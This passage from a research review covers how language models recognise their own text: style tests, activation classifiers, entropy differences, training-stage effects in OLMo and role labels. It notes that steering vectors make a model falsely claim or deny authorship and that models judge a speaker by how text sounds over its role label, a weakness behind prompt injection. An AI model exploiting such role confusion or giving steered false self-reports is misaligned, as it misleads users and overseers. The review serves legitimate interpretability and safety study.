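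Models can use traces of their earlier states, but their answers to yes-or-no questions are weak evidence that they do so well or badly. These traces are also artificial, because someone created them by changing the activations. When a model writes normally, it leaves only traces that it would also have computed when reading the same words.

### Recognising a style

Most research on self-recognition instead tests whether a model can identify text it wrote in an earlier session. The cache from that session is gone, so the model has only the text as evidence.

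*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether an early chat model from Meta could recognize its own writing. The researchers showed the model pairs of texts, such as two summaries of the same news article, and asked which one it had written. It could tell its own texts from people's, partly because its own were usually longer. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its texts from most human ones, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from other chat models' texts.

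Judging one text at a time was harder. The model rated itself a more likely author of its own text than of a person's 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the type of text, compared with about 50% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during chat training.

They also found a direction in the activations associated with correct judgments of authorship. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim to have written nearly any text, including text written by people, and subtracting it made the model deny writing its own. The direction therefore controls what the model says about authorship, and a confident claim of authorship can be independent of who wrote the text.

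By 2026 researchers could tell almost perfectly from a model's activations whether it had written a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences. They averaged each model's activations over a summary and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from the BBC's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 99.99% when the activations came from the article and summary together and 99.16% when they came from the summary alone, where 50% is chance. With the summary alone, a test based only on how predictable the model found the text scored 47.86%, so the classifier was using something other than predictability.

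Ardoin and colleagues describe this as self-recognition, although a classifier told the summaries apart and nobody asked the models who wrote them. Because all the other summaries came from people, the classifier may have learned to recognise machine writing in general rather than the writing of a particular model. Ackerman and Panickssery's model had the most difficulty distinguishing its own texts from those of other models.

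G. and Lindsey did compare models with each other. They measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is summed over every possible next token, and it is close to zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers, with each answer placed where its own reply would go. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. Llama's base model showed no such difference.

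This result is harder to attribute to a general machine style, but it may not involve any judgment about authorship. G. and Lindsey found that a surprising word raises a model's uncertainty about the next word, and an unsurprising word lowers it. Few words in a model's own text are surprising to it, so the entropy of its predictions could be low even if it doesn't represent the text as its own.

The researchers also found that this effect and the verdict about prefills rely on different information. They split the effect of their cache swap into the part along the directions for surprise and entropy and the remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder changed it as much as the full swap did. A model's uncertainty may therefore respond to inserted text that the model accepts as its own when asked.

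#### Style is not memory

A person can recognise their handwriting on a note without remembering writing it. The experiments on style all test this kind of recognition. If a second copy of a model writes an answer in another session, the first copy should recognise the style as readily as its own, even though it didn't write the answer.

Researchers could test memory separately by putting two texts from the same model into one conversation, one that the model wrote there and one that a user pasted in from another session. Style wouldn't help the model tell them apart, so it would have to use the transcript or compare each text with what it had been about to write.

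Ranjan's word pairs come fairly close to such a test. A single word has hardly any style, and the supplied words came from lists of related words, so the model could probably have chosen many of them itself. With so little help from style or predictability, most of the six models did poorly after the delay. High scores for recognising whole texts therefore don't guarantee that an agent can tell which short facts in its context it supplied.

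### Role labels and what training does with them

A role label marks a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In its first phase of training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of writers, so nothing in this phase singles out one of them as the model itself. Chat training does, typically by training the model to produce only the text in its own turns, which are often labeled as the assistant's.

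G. and Lindsey followed the change in OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers published it at several stages of training. At each stage, they compared its entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by other models:

| Stage of training | Own text in the model's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
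| After imitating example answers | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

After the first stage of chat training, the model treated its own text differently only if the text was labeled as its own turn. Later stages extended this effect to text with other labels or none. The effect is strongest when the model speaks as its default assistant rather than as another persona.

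The first two stages of chat training use fixed sets of answers, so the model learns nothing from the consequences of its own writing. Surprisingly, these stages are enough. Ackerman and Panickssery supposed that a chat model recognises its own texts because training gave it experience of them, but such experience seems unnecessary, at least for entropy. One explanation G. and Lindsey offer, but have not confirmed, is that training makes the model more confident during its own turn, which leads to fewer surprises and so makes it more confident still.

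Learning from preferred and rejected answers also helps a model detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested a closely related OLMo model at each stage of training. After imitation training, the model often reported injections, but no more accurately than chance. After preference training, it detected a moderate share of them with almost no false alarms. Further experiments showed that this ability depended on the contrast between better and worse answers, since training on the better answers alone did not produce it.

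The same research found that a Gemma model detected injections most reliably in the standard chat format. Detection was weaker but still free of false alarms when the researchers swapped the roles or removed the labels. When they turned the conversation into a story or gave the speakers names, the model began to report injections that had not happened. Chat training therefore ties the ability partly to the model's usual role, but the ability does not depend entirely on the label.

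Labels affect what models do with a text, as Chen and colleagues found when they labeled a planted error as someone else's. But in ordinary conversations, text labeled as a user's usually also sounds like a user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, and less by its role label.

Even a model that always followed the labels would mistake a prefill for its own words. The software that runs the model has the information needed to distinguish the two, because it picked some of the tokens from the model's probabilities and received the others from someone else, but the standard labels don't include this information.
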